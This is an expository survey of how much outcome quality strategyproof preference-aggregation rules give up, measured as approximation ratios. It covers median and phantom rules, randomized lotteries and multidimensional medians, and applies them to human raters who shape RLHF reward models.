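# The cost of making value aggregation manipulation-proof, measured as approximation ratios

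## What does it mean to make aggregation manipulation-proof, and how is the cost measured?

Value aggregation means combining many people's preferences into one decision, such as a tax rate, an election winner or the behaviour of a widely used AI model. The people who supply the preferences are called raters, though the research literature also calls them agents, voters or labelers. Some raters can often get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. A manipulation-proof procedure prevents this, but it usually chooses worse outcomes than someone who knew everybody's true preferences could. Economists and computer scientists have developed a theory of how large that shortfall must be.

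Two raters must choose one point on a line. The first rater's ideal point is 0 and the second's is 1, and each rater's cost is the distance between her ideal point and the chosen one. The rule picks the midpoint of their reports. If both are honest, the outcome is 1/2 and each has a cost of 1/2. If the second rater instead reports 2, the midpoint moves to 1, her ideal point, so her cost falls to 0 and the first rater's rises to 1. The first rater can bring the midpoint back to 1/2 by reporting −1, but then the second has reason to report 3. The rule doesn't limit this exaggeration, and the reports soon carry little information about what either rater wants.

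### Truthful mechanisms

A mechanism is a rule that turns all raters' reports into an outcome, or into a lottery over outcomes. Write $x_i$ for rater $i$'s true ideal point, $x_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone else, and $f$ for the mechanism. The mechanism is strategyproof, or truthful, if

$$\text{cost}\big(f(x_i, x_{-i}),\, x_i\big) \;\le\; \text{cost}\big(f(x_i', x_{-i}),\, x_i\big)$$

for every rater, every true ideal $x_i$, every false report $x_i'$ and every possible set of reports by the others. The last condition makes the definition strict. A rater facing a strategyproof mechanism has no need to guess what the others will do, and a single profitable lie in a single situation is enough to disqualify a rule.

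*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI models an equivalent condition that goes back to the economists Barberà and Peleg. A rater's menu is the set of outcomes she could bring about by varying her own report while the other reports stay fixed. A mechanism is strategyproof exactly when honesty always gets each rater the outcome she likes best on her menu. Under the midpoint rule, with the other report fixed at 0, the second rater's menu is the whole line. Her favourite outcome is 1, but honesty gets her 1/2.

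A mechanism is group strategyproof if no coalition can coordinate its reports so that all its members gain. A stronger version also rules out deviations in which some members gain and the rest neither gain nor lose. In *Approximate Mechanism Design Without Money*, Procaccia and Tennenholtz prefer the weaker version because, they argue, a person who gains nothing has no reason to join the coalition when side payments are impossible.

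For lotteries, strategyproofness can be defined in two ways. A mechanism is truthful in expectation if no rater can lower her expected cost by lying. It is universally truthful if it amounts to drawing at random from a set of deterministic strategyproof mechanisms. Random dictatorship, which draws one rater at random and chooses that rater's favourite outcome, is universally truthful. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) describes a lottery called left-right-middle that is truthful only in expectation. It selects the leftmost report with probability 1/4, the rightmost with probability 1/4 and their midpoint with probability 1/2. Suppose the raters are at 0 and 1. If both are honest, the rater at 1 has an expected cost of 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2. If she reports 2 instead, the possible outcomes become 0, 2 and 1, and her expected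 cost is 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2. She gains nothing on average, but when the midpoint is drawn, lying reduces her cost from 1/2 to 0.

Work on AI training repeatedly uses a relaxed form of strategyproofness. A mechanism is epsilon-strategyproof if no rater can gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by misreporting.

All these definitions assume that people report their preferences directly. The standard justification is the revelation principle, which Nisan presents in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*. Suppose some procedure, perhaps with many rounds, gives every participant a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Then a designer can build a direct mechanism that collects everyone's honest preferences and plays those strategies for them, with the same result. Any limit on strategyproof mechanisms therefore also applies to every indirect procedure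 of this kind.

### Ratios and differences

Measuring a loss requires an objective, usually either the social cost, which is the sum of all raters' costs, or the maximum cost, which is the cost of the worst-off rater. The measured loss can depend heavily on this choice. In the opening example, the second rater's lie doubles the maximum cost from 1/2 to 1 but leaves the social cost at 1, because every point between two raters has the same total distance to them.

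Let $C(y, x)$ be the chosen objective when the outcome is $y$ and the true ideals are $x$. The cost ratio of a mechanism is

$$\text{cost ratio}(f) \;=\; \sup_{x}\; \frac{C(f(x),\,x)}{\min_{y} C(y,\,x)} \;\ge\; 1 .$$

Where the objective is a benefit $W$ to be maximised, the corresponding measure is the welfare fraction:

$$\text{welfare fraction}(f) \;=\; \inf_{x}\; \frac{W(f(x),\,x)}{\max_{y} W(y,\,x)} \;\le\; 1 .$$

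A ratio of 1 is perfect in both measures. Both are worst-case measures, so a single unfavourable set of preferences determines the ratio, even if it is rare in practice.

Suppose the two totals to compare are 8 and 10. If they measure welfare, the mechanism achieves 8 where 10 was possible, a fraction of 0.8. If they measure costs, it incurs 10 where 8 was possible, a ratio of 1.25, which is the inverse of 0.8. The additive loss is the difference, 2 in both cases. In units a hundred times smaller, the totals become 800 and 1,000, so the ratios do not change but the additive loss becomes 200. Adding a constant changes the ratios but not the additive loss. If every outcome gains 90 units of welfare, the totals become 98 and 100, so the loss is still 2 but the fraction rises to 0.98. A welfare fraction is therefore informative only if zero welfare has a definite meaning.

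In *Truthful Facility Location with Additive Errors*, Golomb and Tzamos (2017) argue that planners often care about the difference between a mechanism's cost and the optimal cost. One of their examples is colleagues choosing a meeting time. If the best schedule makes nobody wait, any finite ratio requires that nobody wait. If the best schedule involves a three-hour wait, a ratio of 2 allows a six-hour wait. The two measures can also rank mechanisms differently. On the interval from 0 to 1, the left-right-middle lottery has the best maximum-cost ratio possible for a truthful lottery, but its additive error is 1/4. Golomb and Tzamos construct another truthful lottery with an additive error of 1/6.

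Papers differ in whether they put the optimum in the numerator or the denominator of the ratio, and some report an additive loss as well as a ratio. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses the additive loss as its main measure and the welfare fraction as a secondary one. A related measure, distortion, is used for rules that work from rankings or other partial information. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare of the chosen policy, in the worst case over all preferences that fit the observed comparisons. Distortion is the inverse of a welfare fraction (for costs, it is the cost ratio). It can be large even when every rater is honest, because a ranking does not reveal how strongly anyone feels. A truthful rule that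 collects only rankings can therefore lose welfare both from the truthfulness requirement and from the missing information.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The trouble with the midpoint rule is an instance of something general. In an election with three options a, b and c, suppose the option with the most first places wins and ties go to the earlier letter. One voter ranks a first and another ranks b first. The third prefers c to b and b to a. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, which a wins, her worst result. By voting for b she gets b. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, use this example to introduce the theorem that Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved. Consider a voting rule that always returns a single winner from three or more options, without any element of chance, and that accepts every possible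 ranking from every voter. At least one of these statements is then true of the rule:

- one fixed voter's favourite always wins (the rule is dictatorial);
- some option can never win, whatever the votes;
- some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting.

Every assumption is needed. Majority vote is strategyproof when there are only two options. The second exception is needed because a designer could discard all but two options in advance and then hold a majority vote.

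Nisan derives the result from Arrow's impossibility theorem, an older result about rules that produce a complete social ranking. Nisan starts with a truthful rule under which every option can win, and compares any two options by moving both to the top of every voter's ranking, keeping each voter's order between them, and seeing which one wins. These comparisons fit together into a complete social ranking. The ranking respects unanimous preferences, and its order of any two options depends only on how voters order those two. Arrow proved that with three or more options only a dictatorship yields such a ranking, so the original rule must be a dictatorship too.

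There are two ways out that keep truthfulness without using payments. One is to assume that people have only certain kinds of preferences. On a line, it is often reasonable to assume single-peaked preferences, meaning that each rater has a favourite point, her peak, and of two points on the same side of the peak she prefers the nearer. Choosing the median report is then strategyproof, because a rater can move the median only by reporting a point on the opposite side of it from her peak, which moves it further away from her. Raters can still manipulate the midpoint rule, so the restriction makes good truthful rules possible but does not make every sensible rule truthful. The restriction is also an assumption about people that a designer cannot impose. Conitzer and Walsh point out that rejecting ballots that are not single-peaked would force some voters to misreport.

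The other way out is to choose by lottery, but this helps only to a limited extent. Gibbard later proved that when voters may rank the options in any order, every truthful lottery is a mixture of rules that each let at most one vote count or at most two options win.

### Why raters may have a stake in the result

*Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010), first circulated in 2007, brought these questions into machine learning. Its leading example is a search company that hires people to score web pages for given queries and trains its ranking function on the pooled scores. For the query "Jaguar", an animal lover might give the car maker's site an unfairly low score to lift pages about the cat, and a car enthusiast might do the opposite. That example is hypothetical, but the second comes from the clothing chain Zara, which forecast demand partly from requests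 by store managers whose pay depended on their own shops' sales. Researchers who had worked on Zara's system believed that managers frequently asked for more stock than they needed, especially when they suspected a shortage.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of adjusting a language model to human preferences, has the same structure. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one response to the other. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. Fitting a single score to each response is statistical estimation when raters broadly agree, but, as Halpern and colleagues stress, it becomes a form of preference aggregation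 when they disagree. In an idealised version with unlimited data, the reward model ranks responses by how often each beats a randomly drawn alternative, as an old voting rule called the Borda count does.

Kleine Buening and colleagues suppose that raters care how the finished model behaves, and might mislabel comparisons to reinforce narratives they favour. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the damage as an externality, because a rater who skews the model toward her own wishes imposes a loss on everyone else its decisions affect. A contractor who will never use the model may care only about finishing the batch. Raters are more likely to care about the model's behaviour when a developer draws them from the public it will serve, or asks them about contested moral and political questions.

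### Payments, and doing without them

If payments were allowed, they could remove the incentive to misreport in the opening example. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total value and charges each participant for the loss her participation causes the others. With raters at 0 and 1, every point between them has the same social cost, so VCG can choose the midpoint and charge each rater the distance from it to the other's reported ideal. If the second rater reports honestly, she is 1/2 from the chosen point and pays 1/2. If she reports 2, the chosen point moves to her ideal, but she pays 1. Her distance and payment add up to 1 in both cases, and no report can lower that total, because the chosen point's distances to 0 and to her ideal always add up to at least the distance between the two. With three or more raters, VCG would choose a median, because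 a median minimizes the social cost. To keep the midpoint, the designer can instead charge each rater the distance her report moved it, and a similar argument shows that misreporting doesn't help. Both schemes assume that raters weigh distance and money on a common scale.

In many settings such charges cannot be used. *Mechanism Design without Money* (Schummer and Vohra, 2007) examines domains in which truthful rules exist without transfers. Citing that work, Procaccia and Tennenholtz note that payments can be unethical, as in political decisions, or illegal, as with organ donation. They add that payments over the internet raise security and banking problems. For RLHF, several research groups have designed VCG-style payments, which Kleine Buening and colleagues consider often impractical. Raters may earn a wage, but a VCG charge differs from a wage because it depends on what each rater reported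 and how much worse off that report made the others.

Procaccia and Tennenholtz turned this constraint into a research programme. They released an early version of their paper in November 2008, presented it at a conference in 2009 and published it in a journal in 2013, and they trace its origins to the regression work of Dekel and colleagues. They proposed giving up the optimal outcome to get truthfulness without payments, and measuring the loss as an approximation ratio. Computer scientists already used such ratios, but mostly for problems too hard to solve exactly, and nearly always with payments available. Here the optimal outcome is easy to compute, as with a midpoint, and incentives are the only obstacle. Economists had long studied mechanisms without money, but they tended to judge outcomes by yes-or-no properties such as Pareto efficiency, which holds when no alternative would help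 someone without hurting anyone else.

The founders confined the programme to what they called highly structured domains because of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. When people may hold any ranking of three or more options, the only deterministic truthful rules are dictatorships and rules that exclude options in advance, so there is no reasonable mechanism whose ratio would be worth improving. The founders therefore began with locating a public facility on a line, where each rater's cost is her distance from it, and noted that the same model describes voters choosing an income tax rate. The model also covers a simple learning problem. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (2026) treats fitting a single constant to raters' labels, with no other information about the cases, as equivalent to locating one facility on a line.

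## What does truthfulness cost when opinions lie on a line?

When the options lie on a line and every rater has single-peaked preferences, many rules are truthful. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits the economist Duncan Black with first discussing such preferences, in 1948, and with showing that choosing the median of the raters' peaks is truthful. The median also wins a majority vote against any other point. Against a point further right, for example, the median rater and everyone to her left prefer the median, and with an odd number of raters they make up more than half.

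### Median rules and phantoms

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified the whole family of rules to which the median belongs. He considered rules that ask each rater only for her peak. If such a rule is strategyproof and Pareto efficient and treats all raters alike, it must add n − 1 points, fixed in advance by the designer, to the n reported peaks and pick the median of all 2n − 1 numbers. Economists call the fixed points phantom voters, or phantoms.

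If all the phantoms sit at the far left of the line, the rule picks the leftmost real peak. If half sit at each end, it picks the ordinary median. Other placements build in a default. Suppose three raters are choosing a tax rate and the designer puts both phantoms at 20%. With peaks at 10%, 30% and 40%, the five numbers are 10, 20, 20, 30 and 40, so the rate is 20%. With peaks at 30%, 40% and 50%, the rate is 30%. The rate differs from 20% only if all three raters want to move it in the same direction, and then it moves to the peak closest to 20%.

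*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) links the phantoms to an older description based on winning coalitions, the groups large enough to keep the outcome on their side of a given point. In the tax example, it takes all three raters to keep the rate at or below 15%, but only one to keep it at or below 25%, because both phantoms are already at or below 25%.

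Without the efficiency requirement, the family grows to include rules with n + 1 phantoms, according to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022). The rule is still truthful if the designer puts all n + 1 phantoms at one point, but they then outnumber the raters, so the outcome is always that point, whatever the raters report.

All these rules are truthful because an honest report gets a rater the best outcome she can bring about. Suppose every number except her report is fixed, and call the middle two of those fixed numbers a and b, with a the smaller. The rule picks her report if it lies between a and b, picks a if her report is lower than a, and picks b if it is higher than b. Her menu, the set of outcomes she can bring about, is therefore the interval from a to b. If she reports her peak, she gets the point of that interval nearest to it, which is the best point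 on the menu when preferences are single-peaked.

Coalitions cannot gain either. A coalition can move the outcome to the right only if at least one member whose peak is at or to the left of the outcome reports a point to the right of it, and that member ends up worse off.

Moulin's list is complete if raters may have any single-peaked preferences. In the model of Procaccia and Tennenholtz, where cost equals distance, a rater is also indifferent between two points equally far to her left and right. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On strategy-proofness and symmetric single-peakedness*, show that such symmetric preferences allow additional truthful rules, whose outcomes can jump. For example, a rule could offer only the points 0 and 1 and pick the one nearer to a majority of the reported peaks. A rater at 0.4 who cares only about distance prefers 0, and reporting her true peak supports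 it. If she minded a move to the left much more than a move to the right, she might prefer 1 and would have to misreport to support it. A proof that no truthful rule can beat some ratio must therefore cover these additional rules as well as the phantom medians.

The ordinary median already minimizes the social cost. Take 2k + 1 raters and move the outcome a distance t to the left of the median. At least k + 1 raters are now further away by t, and the remaining raters, at most k of them, are closer by at most t, so the total rises. With an even number of raters, every point between the two middle peaks gives the same lowest total. The rule must then always pick the same one of the two peaks, such as the left one, because choosing their midpoint would let raters gain by exaggerating, as they can under the midpoint rule. The median therefore has an approximation ratio of 1, so requiring truthfulness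 does not raise the social cost.

### The worst-off rater

The maximum cost is lowest at the midpoint between the leftmost and rightmost peaks. If those peaks are a distance L apart, the midpoint is L/2 from the worst-off rater. Any other point between them is at most L from every rater. So every rule that stays between the extremes, including the median, has a cost ratio of at most 2. The rule that picks the leftmost report is truthful and has a ratio of exactly 2 whenever the peaks differ.

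Procaccia and Tennenholtz proved that no deterministic truthful rule does better. Suppose one did. Put two raters at 0 and 1, and let y be the outcome. Assume y is at least 1/2, since otherwise a mirror image of the argument applies. Now suppose the second rater's true peak is y, while the first rater is still at 0.

1. The lowest possible maximum cost is now y/2, so a ratio below 2 requires a maximum cost below y.
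2. Only points strictly between 0 and y achieve that, so an honest second rater does not get y.
3. If she reports 1, the rule faces the original reports and picks y, her peak.

She gains by lying, so the rule is not truthful. The same bound holds with more raters, because the extra raters can all be placed at 1/2 in both situations without changing the argument.

Procaccia and Tennenholtz use the leftmost report to show that a ratio of 2 is achievable, but a designer has little reason to choose the leftmost report over the median. The median's maximum cost is never higher, and its social cost can be far lower. With one rater at 0 and n − 1 raters at 1, the social cost is n − 1 for the leftmost report and 1 for the median.

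The left-right-middle lottery, which picks each extreme report with probability 1/4 and their midpoint with probability 1/2, reduces the ratio to 3/2. If the extremes are at 0 and 1, the expected maximum cost is

$$\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34,$$

and the optimum is 1/2.

The lottery is truthful because a rater can't reduce her expected distance from the outcome by misreporting. Suppose she exaggerates and pushes the right extreme outward by t. With probability 1/4 the outcome is that extreme, which is now t further from her. With probability 1/2 it is the midpoint, which is now at most t/2 closer. The first change adds t/4 to her expected distance, and the second subtracts at most t/4. Only the raters at the extremes can pull an extreme inward. If the leftmost rater pulls the left extreme inward, both it and the midpoint move away from her.

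This balance also explains the choice of probabilities. Let the midpoint have probability q and each extreme (1 − q)/2. The approximation ratio is then 2 − q, so a larger q is better. But if a rater at one extreme exaggerates her report outward by t, she adds (1 − q)t/2 to her expected distance from the outcome and can subtract qt/2, so the lottery stops being truthful once q exceeds 1/2.

Procaccia and Tennenholtz also proved that no truthful lottery of any form can guarantee a ratio below 3/2 for maximum cost. Suppose two raters report peaks at 0 and 1. Any outcome's distances to the two peaks add up to at least 1, so one of the raters has an expected distance of at least 1/2. Suppose it is the rater at 1. If the reports change to 0 and 2, the outcome's expected distance from 1 must still be at least 1/2, because otherwise a rater whose true peak is 1 would gain by reporting 2. Since 1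 is the midpoint of the new reports, an outcome at distance t from it has a maximum cost of 1 + t. If the raters' true peaks are 0 and 2, the expected maximum cost is therefore at least 3/2, while the optimum is 1.

### Squared distance

Feldman and Wilf (2011), in *Strategyproof Location on a Network and the mini-Sum-of-Squares Objective*, studied a third objective, the sum of squared distances. It gives distant raters more weight than the social cost does, but still counts raters other than the worst-off. The mean of the peaks minimizes it, just as the mean of a set of labels is the single constant that fits them best by least squares.

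Write $\bar x$ for the mean and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the peaks, so that the lowest possible cost is $n\sigma^2$. For any outcome $y$,

$$\sum_i (x_i-y)^2 \;=\; n\sigma^2 + n\,(y-\bar x)^2 .$$

The cost at $y$ is therefore at most twice the optimum exactly when $y$ lies within one standard deviation $\sigma$ of the mean. The median always does. Its distance from the mean is at most the raters' average distance from the median, which is at most their average distance from the mean, because the median minimizes the total distance. The average distance from the mean is at most $\sigma$, so the median's ratio is at most 2. The ratio reaches 2 when half of the raters are at 0 and half at 2, since the cost is then $n$ at the mean and $2n$ at either end.

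Feldman and Wilf show that no deterministic truthful rule improves on this. With half of the raters at 0 and half at 2, a ratio below 2 requires an outcome p strictly between 0 and 2. With half at 0 and half at p, it requires an outcome strictly between 0 and p. Suppose the raters at p in the second arrangement switch their reports to 2 one at a time. By the end the outcome has moved to p, so at least one switch must have brought it closer to p, and the rater who made that switch gained by lying.

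Other phantom rules can follow the mean more closely in some cases and still have a much worse ratio. Suppose all peaks lie between 0 and 1, and the designer spaces the phantoms evenly at 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n. If k raters are at 1 and the rest at 0, the rule picks k/n, which is exactly the mean. But if n − 1 raters are at 0 and one is at 1/n, it picks 1/n, and the cost is n times the optimum. The additive loss is tiny because the peaks are so close together. A designer who expects polarised raters could reasonably prefer this rule to the median despite its worst-case ratio.

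Random dictatorship does no better than the median here. The formula above shows that choosing rater j's peak adds $n(x_j-\bar x)^2$ to the optimal cost. This averages $n\sigma^2$ over all raters, so the expected cost is exactly twice the optimum for every set of peaks. Feldman and Wilf's lottery picks the mean with probability 1/2 and a random rater's peak with probability 1/2. The mean has ratio 1 and random dictatorship has ratio 2, so the lottery's ratio is 3/2 for every set of peaks.

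Raters can manipulate the mean by itself, but the random draw removes their incentive to do so. A rater who shifts her report by t moves the mean by t/n. The lottery picks the mean half the time, so she gains at most t/(2n) in expectation. It picks her own report with probability 1/(2n), and that report is now t away from her true peak, so she also loses t/(2n) in expectation.

The left-right-middle lottery works in the same way, and Feldman and Wilf give a general recipe. It starts from deterministic rules under which a rater who changes the outcome always moves it away from herself, so her distance from it grows by the full amount it moves. Dictatorships have this property, as do rules that pick the report at a fixed position in the order, such as the leftmost or the median. With probability 1/2, the lottery draws one of these rules according to fixed weights and uses its outcome. Otherwise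 it picks the weighted average of all their outcomes. A lie can bring that weighted average closer to the liar by at most the expected increase in her distance from the outcome when a single rule is drawn. Feldman and Wilf show with a counterexample that the recipe does not cover every truthful lottery.

No truthful lottery has a ratio below 3/2 for squared distance. Feldman and Wilf prove this by contradiction. They suppose that some truthful lottery achieves 3/2 − ε, for a small positive ε, and consider two equal groups of raters at a and a + 4. They first show that for some a, the outcome's expected distances from a + 1 and a + 3 add up to more than 3 − 2ε.

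Suppose the claim fails at a = 0. Then one of the two expected distances is at most 3/2 − ε, say the one from 3. When the right-hand group moves from 4 to 3, the expected distance from 3 cannot rise, or a rater at 3 would gain by reporting 4. The distances from 0 and 3 add up to at least 3, so the expected distance from 0 is now at least 3/2 + ε. When the left-hand group then moves from 0 to −1, the expected distance from 0 cannot fall, or a rater at 0 would gain by reporting −1. The groups are again four units apart, at −1 and 3. If the claim fails here too, the expected distance from 2 is at most 3/2 − 3ε. Each repetition lowers this bound by another 2ε. A distance cannot be negative, so the claim must eventually hold.

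The second step converts distances into squared costs. Let D be the outcome's distance from the centre, a + 2. The squared cost is n(4 + D²), and its minimum is 4n. Let S be the sum of the outcome's distances from a + 1 and a + 3. S is 2 if D is at most 1 and 2D otherwise, so D² is at least 2S − 4 in both cases. The expected value of S is more than 3 − 2ε, so the expected value of D² is more than 2(3 − 2ε) − 4 = 2 − 4ε, and the expected cost is more than n(6 − 4ε). Dividing by 4n gives a ratio above 3/2 − ε, which contradicts the assumption.

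### Between the total and the worst-off

A single family of objectives connects the social cost with the maximum cost. For any p of at least 1, the $L_p$ cost is

$$C_p(y,x)=\Big(\sum_i |x_i-y|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

At p = 1 this is the social cost. Larger values of p give more weight to distant raters, and the formula approaches the maximum cost as p goes to infinity. *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (Feigenbaum, Sethuraman and Ye, 2014) proves that the median has a ratio of at most $2^{1-1/p}$ and that no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee a lower one. *Strategic Facility Location with $p$-Norm Social Costs* (Hastings, 2026) treats the deterministic problem on a line as settled by this result.

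The lower bound comes from two raters at 0 and 1. Either end has a cost of 1 and the midpoint has a cost of $2^{1/p-1}$, so the ends have a ratio of $2^{1-1/p}$. A rule with a lower ratio must pick a point strictly inside the interval, so it is not truthful, by the same argument as for the maximum cost. For the upper bound, Feigenbaum and colleagues pair the leftmost rater with the rightmost, the second from the left with the second from the right, and so on. Within each pair, the p-th powers of the distances from the median add up to at most $2^{p-1}$ times the same sum measured from the optimum. Summing over all pairs and taking the p-th root gives a ratio of at most $2^{1-1/p}$.

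Taking the root makes a large difference to the reported ratio. At p = 2, the median's ratio is √2, about 1.41, for the $L_2$ cost, which is the square root of the sum of squared distances, and 2 for the sum itself, although the outcomes are the same. Without the root, the general bound is $2^{p-1}$, which is 4 at p = 3 and grows without limit, whereas $2^{1-1/p}$ never exceeds 2. For lotteries, taking the root of the ratio isn't enough to convert it, because the average of square roots generally differs from the square root of the average. The lottery that mixes the mean with a random rater has a ratio of 3/2 for squared distances and (1 + √2)/2, about 1.21, for the $L_2$ cost, slightly below the square root of 3/2, which is about 1.22.

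For p between 2 and infinity, the best lottery is still unknown. For whole-number values of p above 2, Feigenbaum and colleagues studied truthful lotteries that use fixed probabilities to choose among individual raters' reports, positions in the order of reports and the optimal point. They found that as the number of raters grows, no such lottery guarantees a better ratio than the median. Chan, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under $L_p$-norm Social Cost*, instead used Feldman and Wilf's lottery, which uses the mean. The mean is generally not the optimal point when p differs from 2, so the earlier result does not apply. At p = 3 the lottery's ratio is at most 1.42, compared with 1.59 for the median.

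Feigenbaum and colleagues also proved that every truthful lottery whose outcome shifts and stretches along with the reports has an approximation ratio of at least $(1+2^{1-1/p})/2$, which is 1.29 at p = 3. At p = 2 this bound equals the ratio of Feldman and Wilf's lottery, so no lottery of that kind does better.

### How the price depends on the objective

| Objective | Optimal point | Best deterministic ratio | Best lottery ratio |
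|---|---|---|---|
| Social cost ($L_1$) | median | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared distances | mean | 2 | 3/2 |
| $L_2$ cost | mean | √2 ≈ 1.41 | (1 + √2)/2 ≈ 1.21, among lotteries that shift and stretch with the reports |
| $L_p$ cost, p between 2 and infinity | depends on p | $2^{1-1/p}$ | unknown; at most $(2^{1-2/p}+2^{1-1/p})/2$ |
| Maximum cost | midpoint of the extremes | 2 | 3/2 |

How much truthfulness worsens the result on a line therefore depends on what the designer is trying to minimize. It adds nothing to the total distance, but it can increase the squared distance or the worst-off rater's distance by a constant factor. A team that combines numerical ratings by minimizing absolute error will choose the median, which is already truthful. If the team minimizes squared error instead, it wants the mean, and even the best deterministic truthful rule can produce twice the minimum error.

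A rule designed for one objective can do badly on another. Suppose 99 raters are at 0 and one is at 1. The median is 0, which gives a total of 1, the lowest possible, and a maximum cost of 1. The left-right-middle lottery lowers the expected maximum cost to 0.75 but raises the expected total to 50, because it picks the midpoint half the time and the lone rater's peak a quarter of the time. Feldman and Wilf's lottery has an expected total of 1.98 and an expected maximum cost of 0.995. A designer who is unsure which objective matters most has good reason to use the median, whose ratio is 1 for the total and at most 2 for squared distance or the maximum cost.

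Feigenbaum and colleagues point out that many of these lotteries also rely on each rater's cost being exactly her distance from the outcome, whereas the median remains truthful for any single-peaked cost. Suppose two raters are at 0 and 1, and each one's cost is her squared distance from the outcome. The left-right-middle lottery and Feldman and Wilf's lottery are identical here because there are only two raters. If the rater at 1 is honest, her expected cost is 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8. If she reports 4/3, the midpoint moves to 2/3 and her expected cost falls to 1/3.

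## What changes with several dimensions, several outcomes or a prediction of the best outcome?

On a line, choosing the median report is truthful and minimizes the social cost. When raters disagree about two or more things at once, no deterministic rule that treats all raters alike can do both. The loss is small if the rule picks a single outcome, but much larger if it picks several and each rater uses the one nearest to her.

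### Medians in several dimensions

The coordinate-wise median takes the median report separately in each dimension. Kleine Buening and colleagues, for example, use it to combine the parameters of learned reward models. Suppose each rater wants the outcome to be as close as possible to her own position in straight-line distance. Her report in each dimension affects only the median in that dimension and, as on a line, a lie that changes this median can only move it away from her own coordinate. The rule is therefore truthful, because no lie can bring the outcome closer to her.

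Suppose three raters are at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The median is 0 in both dimensions, so the outcome is (0, 0), which is 1 away from every rater, and the social cost is 3. The social cost is lowest at (0, 1/√3), about (0, 0.58), where it is 1 + √3, or about 2.73. The median differs from this point because it treats the dimensions separately. In the second dimension, two raters are at 0 and only one is above it, so the median is 0. But moving the outcome up slightly from (0, 0) brings it closer to the third rater by the full length of the move and barely changes its distance from the other two, who are directly to its left and right.

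A designer can't simply choose the point of least total distance, because raters can manipulate the outcome. If all three raters are honest, the one at (1, 0) is 1.155 from that point. If she reports a point close to (−0.04, 0.46), the outcome moves there, and her distance falls to about 1.14.

The coordinate-wise median also depends on the choice of axes. If the designer turns the axes by 45 degrees in this example, the outcome becomes (0, 1), with a social cost of 2√2, or about 2.83. In three dimensions, the rule can even pick a point when every rater would prefer another. With raters at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), it picks (0, 0, 0), which is 1 away from each rater, although (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is about 0.82 away from each.

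To bound the loss, let $m$ be the coordinate-wise median and $y$ the point of least total distance. Write $\|\cdot\|_2$ for straight-line distance and $\|\cdot\|_1$ for the sum of the distances along the axes. Then

$$\sum_i\|x_i-m\|_2\le\sum_i\|x_i-m\|_1\le\sum_i\|x_i-y\|_1\le\sqrt d\,\sum_i\|x_i-y\|_2 .$$

The middle step holds because each median minimizes the total distance along its own axis. The ratio is therefore at most √d, which is √2 in the plane. With k raters at (1, 0), k at (0, 1) and one at (0, 0), the ratio approaches √2 as k grows. The lone rater decides both medians, so the outcome is (0, 0) and the social cost is 2k. The midpoint between the two groups would have a social cost of (2k + 1)/√2. According to *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in R^d* (Gravin and Jia, 2025), Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2023) showed that no deterministic truthful rule that treats raters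 alike has a lower ratio in the plane.

A short argument shows that the ratio never exceeds 3 in any number of dimensions, though many researchers believed that it grows like √d, which would make it 10 in 100 dimensions. In each dimension, at least half of the raters are at $m$ or on the far side of it from $y$, so the average distance of all raters from $y$ along that axis is at least half the distance from $m$ to $y$. Combining the dimensions with the triangle inequality shows that n times the distance from $m$ to $y$ is at most twice the optimal social cost. Choosing $m$ instead of $y$ adds at most that much to the raters' total distance, so the total is at most three times the optimum. Gravin and Jia reduced the bound to $\sqrt{6\sqrt3-8}$, about 1.547, for any number of dimensions, and gave examples that approach it as d grows. The worst-case ratio is therefore only slightly higher with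 hundreds of dimensions than with two.

The $L_p$ cost equals the social cost at p = 1 and approaches the maximum cost as p goes to infinity. Chan and colleagues proved in 2026 that the ratio in the plane is √2 for p ≤ 2 and $2^{1-1/p}$ for p ≥ 2. Goel and Hann-Caruthers had conjectured the result for p ≥ 2. In that range the ratio is the same as on a line, so a second dimension does not increase the loss. Hastings independently obtained the same result and showed that the bound of 3 holds in any number of dimensions for every $L_p$ cost.

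### Lotteries in several dimensions

Drawing the axes at random helps, because a bad choice of axes can cause much of the loss. Each draw gives a truthful rule, so the lottery is universally truthful. A segment of length 1 at angle θ to the axes has length |cos θ| + |sin θ| when measured along them. This length is √2 at worst but averages 4/π, about 1.27, over all angles. Putting the average into the chain of inequalities above lowers the ratio for social cost in the plane from √2 to 4/π. Chan and colleagues and Barak (2026) proved this bound independently, and examples with two large groups and a distant lone rater approach it. Nobody has established a general lower bound for lotteries in this setting, so a better lottery may exist.

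For p ≥ 2, random axes no longer improve the guarantee. Feldman and Wilf's lottery picks the mean half the time and a random rater's ideal otherwise. It remains truthful in any number of dimensions, and in the plane it has the better guarantee once p exceeds about 1.6. But its ratio for maximum cost is 2 − 1/n, barely below a dictatorship's 2.

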